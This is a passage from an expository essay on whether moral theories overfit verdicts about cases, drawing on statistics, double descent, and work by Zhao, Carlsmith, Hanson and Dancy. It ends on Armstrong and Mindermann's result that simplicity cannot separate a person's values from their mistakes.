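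Capacity cannot explain this success because it rates a whole family of functions. A family that can match random labels gets the same poor rating whichever member training selects. Wilson instead uses an older result that gives each function its own prior, P. For yes-or-no predictions on n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − d,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / 2n]

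Wilson gives higher priors to functions that compress into smaller files. He cites a calculation using this kind of prior which showed, with 95% confidence, that an image classifier with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6%. He also reports that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He says the reason is an open question.

Wilson's argument again raises the problem of which language to describe theories in. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that preferring small weights amounts to a strong preference for short programs. It also points out that almost anything can count as simple on a finite set of data if the programming language is chosen to suit it.

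### Exceptions in moral theories

These machine-learning papers do not discuss moral theories, so any lesson for ethics is an inference from them. The closest published comparison is *The Rise of Particulars*, which likens machine-learning models to the feminist ethics of care, an approach that rejects general moral frameworks and responds instead to the needs of the particular people affected. The paper draws this analogy because trained models often keep more of the detail that distinguishes cases than a human mind can grasp. The analogy makes it easier to imagine an ethics without a short list of principles, but it doesn't show that such an ethics would judge new cases correctly.

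Double descent gives somewhat more support to the case against measuring a moral theory's complexity by counting its principles. If that count is the wrong measure, a theory with dozens of exceptions could still do well on new cases, and agreement with every verdict would not be enough to show that a philosopher has overfitted in the way Powers describes.

An exception made to fit a mistaken verdict does less harm when it is narrow. The complex rule about promises in the previous section had three broad exceptions, such as the one for employers. If the original verdicts were mistakes, these exceptions spread them to many new cases. Suppose each exception had instead covered only the original case, such as one promise to one landlord on one particular afternoon. The rule would still match all 20 verdicts, but it would treat later promises exactly as the simple rule does. Philosophers tend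 to dismiss such narrow exceptions as ad hoc and look for a general reason behind them. This is a good way to make discoveries when the verdict is right, but when the verdict is wrong, it turns a harmless overfit into one that gets new cases wrong.

A defender of parsimony can answer that the rule with pinpoint exceptions is the simple rule plus a list of the verdicts it ignores. The two rules differ only on the listed cases, so the simple rule decides every new case. Belkin and colleagues describe choosing the smoothest perfect fit as a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation of the data. This answer seems right. The experiments undermine counting principles, but the large models succeed because something steers them towards simple functions, so there is still reason to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well.

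The listed cases matter more in ethics than in machine learning, where researchers judge a model by its predictions on new data. The tenant wants to know whether breaking the promise to the landlord is permissible. As Williamson pointed out, a theory that fits a mistaken verdict does not reveal the mistake.

A philosopher with a few dozen cases also probably does not meet the conditions for benign overfitting. Real situations have plenty of minor directions, since any two promises differ in countless incidental ways. But philosophers' examples usually omit those details, so a case described in three sentences has few minor directions to absorb errors. The number of important directions is also a problem. With five duties like those on Ross's list and 30 cases, the k/n part of the formula is about 0.17. If each pair of duties can also interact, there are 15 important directions and k/n rises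 to 0.5. These figures only indicate scale, because the theorem's constants are unknown, but they suggest that the shortage of cases would be a problem even if the noise did no harm.

Wilson's inequality supports the same conclusion. Suppose a theory matches 30 independent verdicts and had a prior probability of one in a million. At 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees only that the theory's error rate on new verdicts is at most about 53%, which is no better than tossing a coin. With 1,000 verdicts, the limit falls to about 9%. The theory's true error rate might be far below 53%, but a perfect fit to 30 verdicts would not establish that.

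A philosopher also has to decide which details are minor. In the theorem, the minor directions are those along which examples vary little. But morally irrelevant details, such as the colour of people's clothes, can vary a lot, while a relevant one, such as whether a promise was made under threat, may hardly vary at all. Telling them apart relies on moral beliefs that did not come from fitting the cases.

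Both mathematical results also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Neither helps with correlated error, because if the original judgments share a prejudice, a smallest-norm fit extends it to new cases along with the rest of the pattern.

A philosopher who adds exceptions until a theory only just accommodates every known counterexample may be in the worst position, because in double descent the error on new data peaks where a model can barely fit the data it has. Getting past the peak would mean comparing a vast number of perfectly fitting theories and picking the smoothest, which nobody can do by hand. The moral sense a person acquires over a lifetime is perhaps a better candidate for benign overfitting than any written theory, since it draws on far more cases and far more detail.

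## Philosophical arguments that ethics is unlike statistics

At least seven differences between ethics and statistics might undermine the comparison between moral theories and curves. Only some of them support keeping every exception to a moral rule. Some suggest that overfitting is a worse problem in ethics than in statistics, and some only remove a reason to prefer simple theories. A few would make the comparison fail entirely if they held up.

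### Testing theories and choosing cases

Scientists who suspect overfitting can hide part of their data, fit a curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden part. Powers doubts that ethicists can do the same, because it is unclear which verdicts they should hide and they may not have enough good ones to spare. A weather forecaster can also check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but no such observation shows whether a moral theory is right about an unfamiliar case. Scientists sometimes compare a model with a simpler one that does equally well. Powers thinks simplicity can only break ties between moral models, and that it is hard to tell when two models are tied. Scientists may also distrust a model that disagrees with most others. Moral theories mostly agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones, such as whether to harm one person to save many, and counting how many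 theories support each answer would be a poor way to settle the hard cases.

A defender of the comparison can answer that philosophers already test theories on new data, since a fresh counterexample is usually a case that the theory's author had not considered. But the author then revises the theory to handle the case, so the case becomes part of the data behind the new version and can no longer test it. Hiding a few verdicts to use as a test set would not help much either. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, even the true theory has only about a one in three chance of matching all five hidden ones. If the people who gave the verdicts share a prejudice, the hidden verdicts will contain it too. Without a good test set, overfitting is harder to notice. Philosophers also can't use a standard method for deciding how heavily to penalise complexity, which is to try several penalties and keep the one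 whose theory best predicts the hidden data.

The cases are also an odd sample, because philosophers invent them to refute theories, whereas pollsters try to question people at random. Powers finds 25 cases listed under the trolley problem in the index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with further variations. Writers on moral responsibility have a similar stock of science-fiction stories about people who seem to act freely but could not have done anything else.

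Experimenters also choose unusual conditions on purpose, because rival theories agree about easy cases and only hard ones can distinguish them. Choosing which situations to examine does no harm unless they are chosen by their results. Suppose that a rule about promises is true, that people judge 1,000 promises, and that 5% of their verdicts are wrong. The rule will conflict with about 50 verdicts. If critics publish only those 50, the rule will seem to fail every time, and a philosopher who adds exceptions to accommodate them will be fitting only errors. To judge the rule, readers would also need to know about the other 950 verdicts, but verdicts that agree with a theory rarely make publishable examples.

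### Theories that change verdicts

A moral theory can change a person's verdicts about cases, whereas fitting a curve leaves the measurements unchanged. In 1985, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but by 2008 she thought this was wrong. *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (Tomasz Herok, 2023) describes how Alexander Friedman persuaded her. Friedman argued that nobody had satisfactorily explained why diverting the trolley should be permissible, and that there was good reason to think it wrong, because duties not to harm people seem weightier than duties to help them.

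Scientists also reject readings for theoretical reasons, usually after checking the instrument, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a scientist can keep the rejected reading in a notebook, while someone who comes to see a case differently may be unable to recover their original reaction. Simple theories face this problem as much as complicated ones. A utilitarian who has gradually stopped minding the theory's unpleasant conclusions will find that it fits their verdicts well, but this is no evidence for utilitarianism, because believing the theory produced the fit. A sensible precaution is to write down verdicts before theorizing, and to revise them only for reasons that might persuade someone who did not already hold the theory.

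### A priori reasoning and explanation

Some philosophers think that ethics is *a priori*, meaning that its truths do not depend on observation, and conclude that rules for handling data do not apply to it. Beckstead questions the premise but relies more on his example of the unreliable continuity test, since mathematics is as a priori as any subject. Suppose the people using the test cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous (roughly, that a curve with a definite slope at every point has no breaks). They then find a function that seems differentiable but fails the test. They should ask how often the test is wrong before they give up the generalization. The generalization is true, so any apparent counterexample is a mistake.

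This reply succeeds because people can make errors about a priori matters and can reason about how likely those errors are. Mathematicians still have an advantage, because they can eventually compare their test with a proof and learn how reliable it was. Moral philosophers have few proofs they could use this way.

A different objection is that a moral theory should tell us what to do and why, and need not predict what anybody thinks. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a theory of what we ought to do is not an attempt to explain our common moral judgments, and that it could reject all of them and still be better than a theory that matched them closely.

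Curve fitting can, however, aim at something other than predicting judgments. In Beckstead's version, the scientist wants to know people's true heights and uses the readings on the scale only as evidence of them. A moral theorist can likewise try to find out what is right and use verdicts as fallible evidence. Someone who gives this answer can no longer use the argument for simplicity based on Akaike's criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict further verdicts, but can still use the Bayesian argument, which concerns which rule is true.

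A model might predict right and wrong perfectly without explaining why any act is right or wrong. Powers gives the example of some utilitarians who believe that the right act is the one with the best actual results. Since nobody can choose by results they cannot foresee, these utilitarians can use "do what you expect to have the best results" as a model that usually identifies the right act, even though they think it is false as a moral law and is not what makes the act right. An accurate model still helps with explanation, because it rules out any moral law that would give different answers. But we could not use the model alone to explain to someone why we were entitled to break a promise to them. The trained moral sense that might be a case of benign overfitting has the same weakness.

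### Whether verdicts are evidence

Herok challenges the assumption behind the comparison, held by many philosophers, that ethicists treat moral intuitions as scientists treat observations. He argues that ethicists never in fact support a claim publicly by saying that it is intuitive. For example, in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that it would be wrong to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad. Plato then gives a reason, that friends owe it to friends to do them good, and does not appeal to how obvious the verdict seems.

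Herok also rejects the idea that verdicts are data and principles are the best explanation of them. In one version of the trolley case, the bystander can save the five only by borrowing a nail file from the person on the other track without permission. Thomson's friends thought this was permissible, but she was unsure. If verdicts were data, Herok says, she should have surveyed more people or asked whose intuition was stronger. Instead, she agreed with her friends on the ground that the right to a nail file is trivial.

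On Herok's account, intuitions help philosophers discover arguments but do not justify conclusions. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists do not treat dreams as evidence. Nevin Climenhaga thinks that if philosophers did not treat intuitions as evidence, it would be a strange coincidence for respected theories to fit our intuitions so well. Herok replies that philosophers naturally look first for reasons to believe what already seems true. *If philosophers aren't using intuitions as evidence, what are they doing?* suggests another possibility, that philosophers appeal to intuitions only to explain their positions to readers.

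Herok mainly describes what philosophers write, and a description of current practice cannot show that the method Hanson and Beckstead recommend is bad. Curve fitting requires only that verdicts be right more often than chance, and Herok allows that the detective's hunch may be good private evidence. His account even adds to the worry about overfitting. He points out that Thomson gives reasons against pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but none in favour. If philosophers look for reasons mainly on the side that already seems right, they are likely to find principles that support their mistakes.

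A stronger objection would be that verdicts about cases should not count as evidence. *Conclusion*, a set of slides from a 2024–25 lecture course on moral psychology, holds that arguments meant to yield moral knowledge cannot use premises about particular cases unless something else supports those premises. The slides contrast this with the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view that an intuition justifies a belief until we find a reason to reject it. If no verdict had any weight, there would be no data about cases to fit. But the remaining general principles would need support too, and anyone who accepted them because they seemed true would face the same objection.

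### Why fit curves without moral truths?

Most of these replies assume that a verdict can be right or wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths, so on their view a curve seems to have nothing to approximate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, treats ethics as a way of deciding what to do rather than a way of describing something that already exists. He asks why people who see ethics this way should bother with principles. They could do whatever seems reasonable in each case, which would match every verdict.

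One of his examples is a set of three claims:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to spend money on a suit even when a donation of the same size could save a child far away.
- The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.

Each claim sounds right, but they cannot all be true. A realist has to work out which is false. It is less clear why an anti-realist must do the same, rather than buy the suit, rescue any child drowning nearby and leave the conflict unresolved.

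Carlsmith considers several objections to deciding ethical questions case by case. One is that slaveholders could have defended their habits in the same way. He says anti-realists must first explain what it means for a policy to be wrong and why systematic thinking would correct it. Another is that the policy looks overfitted. Scientists avoid overfitting because simple models are usually better guides to the truth, but Carlsmith asks, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?" A third is that people without principles may find it hard to predict their own choices, and he replies that ethics is not about self-prediction. Finally, intuition might give no answer in a new situation. He grants that this matters but says intuition usually gives some guidance and people can often wait to decide until the situation arises.

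Carlsmith is also dissatisfied with two common reasons for being systematic. Some anti-realists say they prefer their values to be consistent. Strict consistency does not depend on such a preference, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it. Looser kinds of order, such as treating apparently similar cases alike, are optional. A preference for that kind of order is only one of the things a person cares about, and Carlsmith sees no reason to expect it to outweigh suffering, death or joy.

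Others appeal to *money pumps*, sequences of trades that leave people where they started but with less money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they start with A, they might pay to exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. Carlsmith finds this argument less convincing than he used to. He thinks such sequences are rare in real life, and someone who sees one coming can choose an option and stick to it. Making the preferences coherent also means giving up a preference that reflects something the person cares about. Someone who wants more money or influence might gain more from practising public speaking than from making their preferences coherent.

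### Choosing what to value

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) offers a different reason to do ethics, which is partly that theorizing shows people which policies they can actually have. For example, nobody can blame people who let nearby children drown, never blame people who buy suits, and treat the two groups alike. Theorizing can also show people what they are already doing, because people who judge case by case cannot see what their choices add up to. A slave owner who believes that he treats all men equally is mistaken about himself, and he can discover this by working out what his principle implies.

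The rest of his answer is about choosing what to be. Carlsmith imagines someone eating pork who hears about a dog that lives for months in a cramped crate. The diner is horrified, then remembers that farmed pigs live in similar conditions, but feels little for them. The diner wonders whether the difference is that dogs have soft fur, but drops the idea after imagining a hippo in a crate and being horrified again. The curve that best fits these reactions is "I care about the animals that my culture treats as important".

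A statistician could stop there, but the diner still has to decide whether to eat the pork. The diner may look at the dog again, conclude that its suffering was what mattered, and refuse the pork because pigs suffer too. Carlsmith thinks the diner would then care about pigs, even if the diner still felt cold towards them. Ethics differs from statistics here because the diner's choice of principle helps to determine what the diner values, while a physicist's choice of curve does not affect the next measurement.

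Carlsmith therefore gives anti-realists a reason to draw curves, but not much reason to prefer simple ones. He warns against simplifying oneself to be easier to understand, and he accepts that self-examination competes with other good uses of time. Overfitting still does some harm on his account, because a list of the diner's reactions to dogs, pigs and hippos would be accurate but would not show that the diner would probably have accepted cruelty to dogs in a culture that practised it. People who want to know what kind of force they are in the world need a description that also holds in situations they have not yet faced, and simplicity can help with that for ordinary statistical reasons.

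### Zhao's case that simplicity needs realism

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* (2024), Michael Zhao argues that anti-realists may have no justification for what he calls *radical moral theorizing*, the search for a consistent, simple and deep theory even if it means rejecting many verdicts. The natural justification is that such a theory is more likely to be true, a claim Zhao supports with an argument from probability. Anti-realists cannot use this justification because they deny that there are moral facts for a theory to match.

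Zhao's thesis about anti-realists applies to *error theorists*, who think that all moral claims are untrue, and *non-cognitivists*, who think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. Zhao's realists include people who think that moral truths depend on human attitudes. These people can still use the natural justification, because if a moral error is a departure from what someone would judge when calm and well informed, there is still a truth to approximate. Carlsmith is wary of defining moral truth as wherever reflection ends, because reflection might end anywhere, even in a wish to maximize the number of bricks.

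Zhao considers several substitutes for truth. Simple theories might be more convenient, but people make most everyday moral judgments with little effort, while utilitarianism can require very complex calculations. Convenience also seems an odd reason to believe that we may kill one person to save five. And there is no clear way to decide how many verdicts to give up for a given gain in convenience.

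Fairness might instead require us to reject arbitrary distinctions. Kagan imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when to help someone being whipped closely fit a principle based on skin colour, but this fit does not justify the principle. Kagan concludes that we should reject any distinction that a more general one cannot explain. Zhao replies that most people accept some unexplained distinctions even after reflection, such as the difference between drowning someone and letting them drown. Every theory also needs at least one unexplained distinction, because explanations have to end somewhere. The claim that a theory should have as few of these distinctions as possible already assumes that simplicity is good.

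Some philosophers may just like unified principles. Jonathan Bennett explained his preference for general principles as a wish to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that morality also governs what we demand of other people, and that it would be overbearing to blame them based on a taste they do not share. He still allows anti-realists to repair troublesome inconsistencies and drop distinctions they reject on reflection, but he thinks they should not overturn many verdicts for the sake of a simple theory.

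### Replies to Zhao

The archive record for Zhao's paper lists no works that cite it, but Zhao discusses one reply and other writing suggests several more. *Quasi-realists* such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are non-cognitivists who try to justify talk of moral truth. To them, "it is true that lying is wrong" just means that lying is wrong. They could therefore try to repeat the argument from probability without mentioning moral facts. If this worked, it would also restore the earlier calculations about promises.

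Zhao sees three obstacles. The calculations need degrees of confidence, but Michael Smith has argued that disapproval varies only in strength, which already represents how wrong an act seems, so nothing is left to represent confidence. Nicholas Makins suggests that confidence might correspond to a lack of mixed feelings. But it is unclear how mixed feelings could represent confidence in one moral claim assuming another is correct, or why they should obey Bayes's theorem. Zhao presents these obstacles as reasons for pessimism, not as a refutation.

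Two readers' comments on Carlsmith's first essay suggest other replies. One reader argues that anti-realists might be wrong, and that if nothing is at stake when anti-realism is true, they may as well act as though realism were true. But an anti-realist can reply that something is at stake, since rejecting a verdict may mean giving up something they care about. The other reader points out that many people have to share moral rules, so the rules must be simple enough to remember and apply. This partly answers Zhao's point about convenience, because one person's effortless intuition can't serve as a public rule. But it supports only as much simplicity as memory and cooperation require, and this reader thinks rules should otherwise fit people's intuitions as closely as possible.

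An anti-realist could also treat verdicts as noisy signs of their own settled attitudes. Zhao notes that people may approve of a policy described as having a 90% chance of success, then reject it when it is described as having a 10% chance of failure. Someone who wants to act on stable attitudes has a reason to smooth out such differences, whether or not there are moral facts. But smoothing would reduce only noise, and would preserve a steadily held prejudice because it is one of the person's settled attitudes.

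### What each difference changes

| Effect on the comparison | Differences |
|---|---|
| Would undo it if correct | Ethics is a priori; verdicts are not evidence; there are no moral truths |
| Weakens the case for simple theories | Theories can change the verdicts that support them; a moral theory need not predict judgments |
| Strengthens the worry about overfitting | Ethics has no independent test set; philosophers select cases that conflict with theories |

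The a priori objection fails, and the objection about evidence would count against intuitive principles as well as judgments about cases. The most serious of the three objections is that there are no moral truths. If that is right, the comparison fails as Beckstead understands it, though anti-realists can still fit principles to their judgments to understand themselves or to reduce the influence of passing moods.

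Realists can still compare ethics to statistics, but the comparison does not commit them to simple theories. Zhao concludes that realists should give up many verdicts to fit a theory only if they expect the moral truth to be simple or if they have limited confidence in ordinary judgments. Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he had little reason to give them up to fit a theory. Michael Huemer, another realist, suspects that prejudice and the wording of cases distort many intuitions, and is more willing to revise them.

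## Philosophical arguments about whether the correct morality is simple

Someone may prefer a simple moral theory because they think morality itself is simple, or because they think verdicts about cases are too unreliable to support a more detailed theory. People often conflate these two reasons, but either can hold without the other. An economist with ten years of patchy data may fit a straight line without believing that the underlying relationship is linear.

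### Simple theories as a response to unreliable verdicts

Hanson's argument for simpler moral principles rests on the unreliability of our intuitions and doesn't require the moral truth to be simple. Large errors produce bumps in the data that look like bends in the curve, so the more error we expect, the harder it is to tell a real moral distinction from a mistake. He concludes that people who expect more error should prefer simpler principles that depend less on context. He says that distrusting a broad enough range of our intuitions might lead us to something as general as utilitarianism.

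Suppose there are ten kinds of promise, and breaking each kind is wrong to a different degree. The true degrees of wrongness have a standard deviation of 1, and people's ratings of them contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. A detailed theory gives each kind of promise the average of its own ratings, while a simple theory gives all ten kinds the average of all the ratings. With n ratings of each kind, the expected squared distance from the truth, averaged over the ten kinds, is 9/n for the detailed theory and 1 + 0.9/n for the simple one.

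| Ratings of each kind of promise | Error of the detailed theory | Error of the simple theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

The simple theory is false because it rules out differences that exist, but with fewer than nine ratings of each kind, it comes closer to the truth than the detailed theory.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a draft of Hanson's paper "really fascinating" in a message headed *Re: Engaging Bioethics* (2001), and thought that a maturing AI might use similar concepts to learn human ethics. He later disagreed with Hanson's conclusion. Yudkowsky accepts that a simple model can predict better even when the truth is complicated, but he thinks that human values are complicated and that we have enough data to learn something about how. Fitting a straight line to a thousand points, even noisy ones, may waste most of the information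 in them. He would place us in the bottom row of the table in the example above.

Whether he is right depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose that half the variance of the errors comes from prejudices that all the raters share, with a separate prejudice about each kind of promise. The detailed theory's error then never falls below 4.5, however many people we ask. The simple theory averages over the ten prejudices, so its error falls to about 1.45 and it remains more accurate. If one prejudice instead raised or lowered all ten ratings equally, it would bias both theories equally, and the detailed theory would again be more accurate once there were enough ratings. Plentiful data therefore answers Hanson's argument only if people's prejudices are not specific to the distinctions in the detailed theory. He thinks they are specific in this way in medicine, his own example.

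Yudkowsky also fears that people underestimate how much reasoning it takes to apply a simple principle. If they reduce morality to four commandments, they will construct elaborate rationalizations for why the commandments permit what they already wanted to do. They then make their errors when applying the theory, where nobody counts them. A rule that lets people break promises given any "sufficient excuse" carries the same risk.

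Yudkowsky proposes handling noise by another method, nearest neighbours, which predicts the value at a new point by averaging, say, the ten closest observed points. It assumes only that similar cases have similar answers, and nothing about the shape of the curve. He sees equality before the law as a moral version of this method. Laws can be numerous and complicated, but they make people treat neighbouring cases alike, because people tend to favour their friends when they tailor decisions to the individual.

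This method still has to become coarser as the noise increases. If a billion verdicts contain only as much information as a thousand clear ones, we should average about a million neighbours at a time. If they contain only as much as ten, we should average a hundred million, and the result will be about as crude as a theory with ten adjustable parts. Averaging also gives poor guidance about cases that are not very similar to any that people have judged. Yudkowsky's proposal does not require us to assume that morality has a simple form, but we still could not draw fine distinctions from very noisy verdicts.

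### Zhao's argument from likelihood

Zhao gives a reason to think that the moral truth is itself simple, adapting an argument that Elliott Sober developed from the work of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably wrote them together, because a common cause makes the match far more likely than two separate causes do.

In ethics, the pattern to explain is that injuring people, breaking promises, failing to return kindness and so on are all wrong. A pluralist such as Ross explains this with a separate duty for each, while a unified theory explains it with one feature that all these acts share, such as causing suffering. If there are ten possible duties, each of which might or might not hold, pluralism allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong, only one of which is the pattern we find. Suppose the unified theory has 20 candidate features,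 each of which produces a different pattern. If all the patterns each theory allows are equally probable, the actual one has a probability of 1/1,024 under pluralism and 1/20 under the unified theory. The evidence then favours the unified theory by about 51 to 1, so pluralism remains more probable only if it was more than about 51 times as plausible beforehand.

That figure assumes that each act independently has a 50% chance of being wrong, but a pluralist can say that injury and betrayal were always more likely to be wrong than permissible. If each of the ten acts had a 90% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about 35%, compared with 5% under the unified theory. The evidence would then favour pluralism by about 7 to 1. It would favour neither theory if the chance for each act were about 74%. The pluralist needs a reason for such figures that is independent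 of the ten verdicts, since otherwise those verdicts would be counted twice.

The duties may also hold or fail together. Promise-keeping, honesty and gratitude, for example, might all depend on what people owe to those who trust them. If the ten duties form three such groups, pluralism allows only eight patterns, and the evidence favours pluralism by 2.5 to 1.

The 20 features need not be equally probable either. If the feature that fits is an odd one that should have been given only a one in 1,000 chance beforehand, the unified theory's advantage disappears.

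Zhao first assumes that some feature fits all the facts, then allows for mistaken judgments and for a unified theory that conflicts with some of them. If 20% of verdicts are wrong and only the best-fitting feature is counted, the unified theory's advantage over pluralism falls from 51:1 to about 5.5:1 even when that feature matches all ten verdicts, because a perfect match is now partly luck. With one mismatch the advantage is about 1.4:1, and with two, pluralism leads by about 3:1. Causing suffering would probably fail to match some verdicts, since people often think it wrong to break a promise to someone who will never find out.

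Zhao's argument therefore works well against a list of duties with no explanation of why those duties are on it, but it is much weaker against a pluralist who can explain why we should expect several duties.

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Sober and Huemer each examined whether the best reasons for valuing simplicity in science also apply to philosophical theories, and that both reached negative conclusions. Huemer distrusts many ordinary moral intuitions, which is one reason to favor simple theories, but he doubts the other reason, that parsimony is a guide to truth in philosophy.

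### Reasons to expect a complicated morality

Ross was willing to leave his list of duties without a unifying principle, and later philosophers have questioned why anyone would expect one. In 1985, the British philosopher Bernard Williams asked why the truth about ethics, if there is one, should be simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes his view that no theory of morality could be very interesting, tidy or complete in itself. In curve-fitting terms, Williams also accused ethical theories of underfitting. According to The New York Review of Books, he complained that they force all our reasons for acting into "some immensely simple model" and leave out the personal projects that give our lives meaning.

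The American philosopher Thomas Nagel went further, writing that simplicity and elegance are usually grounds for thinking a philosophical theory false. Beckstead notes that Nagel and Larry Temkin, who supervised Beckstead's dissertation, are deeply sceptical about using simplicity as a standard in moral philosophy. Beckstead does not try to answer them, because his arguments do not rely heavily on simplicity. Even someone who agrees with Nagel could use a simple theory as a rough guide when verdicts are very noisy, as in the example of the ten kinds of promise.

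The philosopher Douglas Portmore accepts that moral theories can overfit but denies that simplicity is itself a virtue. He recognizes only four virtues in an explanation: modesty, coherence, unifying power and predictive power. He could still reject an exception for one disagreeable landlord, because it unifies nothing and predicts nothing. However, he would not count complexity against a theory that explained many verdicts and predicted new ones.

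Zhao suggests that whether people expect morality to be simple depends on what they think moral facts are. Moral naturalists, who think that ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simplicity because natural phenomena, such as gravity, often have simple explanations. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are separate from nature, so the success of simple scientific theories doesn't give them the same reason to expect simplicity. But naturalists could also expect complexity, since some parts of nature, such as the immune system, are complex. If moral facts are about what human beings need from one another, they may resemble the complicated facts of medicine more than the simple laws of mechanics.

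Naturalists also have reason to expect complexity because of how human values arose. Evolution and culture gave us many different values, including love of children, loyalty to allies, resentment of cheats and disgust. Each spread because it helped people in certain situations, and nothing ensured that they would all follow from one principle. Hanson uses the same kind of history to argue that some of these values are errors. If we learned that our intuitions came from an experiment that generated hundreds of odd moral intuitions at random, he argues, we would trust them less. "Keep your promises" seems more trustworthy because it would probably evolve in most intelligent social creatures.

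A messy history could show either that morality is complicated or that our judgments are distorted, depending on what makes moral claims true. The complexity of our values is part of moral truth if that truth depends on what human beings would value after reflection, but if moral truth is independent of us, the complexity is only evidence about how we make moral judgments.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) denies that human values are irreducibly complex. People can often predict what a near-stranger would think of an outcome the stranger has never considered, because many values are means to others. For example, anyone who knows that a person wants to stay healthy can infer that the person would object to a poisoned reservoir. A huge list of values may therefore follow from a much shorter list of basic ends, though there could still be dozens of these.

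Even if morality is complicated, that is not a reason to accept any particular complicated theory. A detailed theory has more ways to be wrong, and knowing that the truth has many parts does not reveal what they are. A post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, *An ad-hominem attack on anti-consequentialism*, also warns that published work may make the case for complexity look stronger than it is. Philosophers with simple moral views have little to write about, because once they have settled on a goal, social scientists can work out how to achieve it, while philosophers with complicated views can keep publishing. If this is right, the number of philosophers who defend complicated theories is weak evidence that morality is complicated.

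### Particularism

*Particularism* is the view that no finite set of principles captures what is right in every case. Its best-known defender is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Particularists usually argue from *holism* about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. For example, the fact that something would give people pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but the pleasure a crowd would take in a public hanging seems to make the hanging worse.

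Holism alone does not establish particularism. Suppose ten features of a situation can matter. If each always counts the same way, a theory needs ten weights. If each pair can also interact, as pleasure and cruelty do, it needs 55. If every combination can have its own effect, it needs 1,023. The last two theories are holistic, but they are still finite. To establish particularism, Dancy's supporters must also claim that infinitely many features can matter, or that features can combine in infinitely many ways.

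Particularism also requires our verdicts about individual cases to be highly reliable. If the relevance of every feature can change without limit from one case to the next, we can infer little about new cases from old verdicts, and we cannot correct a mistaken verdict by comparing it with verdicts about similar cases. Hanson cites Dancy as a philosopher who thinks we should not doubt our intuitions about cases.

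Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object that wise people can judge unfamiliar situations well, and that the best explanation is that they have grasped general principles. A particularist can reply that wise people compare new cases with similar past ones, as the nearest-neighbours method does. But this comparison requires a standard for which similarities matter. If the standard is the same in every case, it works like a principle. If it varies without limit, past cases cannot explain why wise people judge new ones well.

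### Simplicity depends on the language

So far, "simple" has meant having few principles or features, but the number a theory has depends on the words available to state it. A second post on the same blog, *An ad-hominem attack on an ad-hominem attack on non-consequentialism*, suggests that nothing could be simpler than "live virtuously". Consequentialists might answer that the word "virtuously" leaves all the detail unstated. The post points out that "maximize the good" also leaves a lot unstated, including what to count as good, how to measure it, and whether animals and future people count.

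This affects Zhao's calculation. Suppose that a language has a single word, "blick", for any act that is an injury, a broken promise or a failure to return kindness. A pluralist could then claim to have a unified theory, on which all these acts are wrong because they are blick. If we allow a word like this for every combination of the ten kinds of act, there are 1,024 candidate features instead of 20, and the unified theory loses its 51-to-1 advantage entirely. Zhao's argument therefore needs a shorter list, limited to features that could genuinely explain why an act is wrong.

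Kolmogorov complexity, which measures simplicity by program length, has the same problem. Changing the programming language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough data, that difference would stop mattering. But a philosopher's verdicts on 30 yes-or-no cases contain at most 30 bits of information, and a translation program could be thousands of bits long, so the choice of language could easily affect which theory is favored more than the verdicts do.

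We could insist on a language whose words stand for things that matter morally. But utilitarians would choose words such as "suffering", and Ross would want "promise" and "gratitude" as well, so they would still be arguing about which things matter morally.

### Separating values from mistakes

Fitting principles to verdicts also means deciding which verdicts are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simplicity alone cannot settle which ones are. The paper studies *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers what a person values from what the person does.

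In their model, a person's *policy*, π, specifies what the person does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and errors of reasoning. The observer knows the whole policy and has to find a planner and a reward function such that

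p(R) = π

Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because the planner might ignore R and always produce π. Suppose a tenant keeps promises to friends but breaks promises to landlords. The table shows five accounts that predict this behaviour perfectly.

| Account | What the tenant values | How the tenant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Keeping promises | Sensibly, except when resentment of landlords interferes |
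| Indifferent | Nothing | By following a fixed list of actions |
| Greedy | Doing exactly what the tenant in fact does | By taking the most valued action every time |
| Anti-greedy | Not doing what the tenant in fact does | By taking the least valued action every time |
| Reversed | Breaking promises | By acting as the ordinary tenant would with the opposite values |

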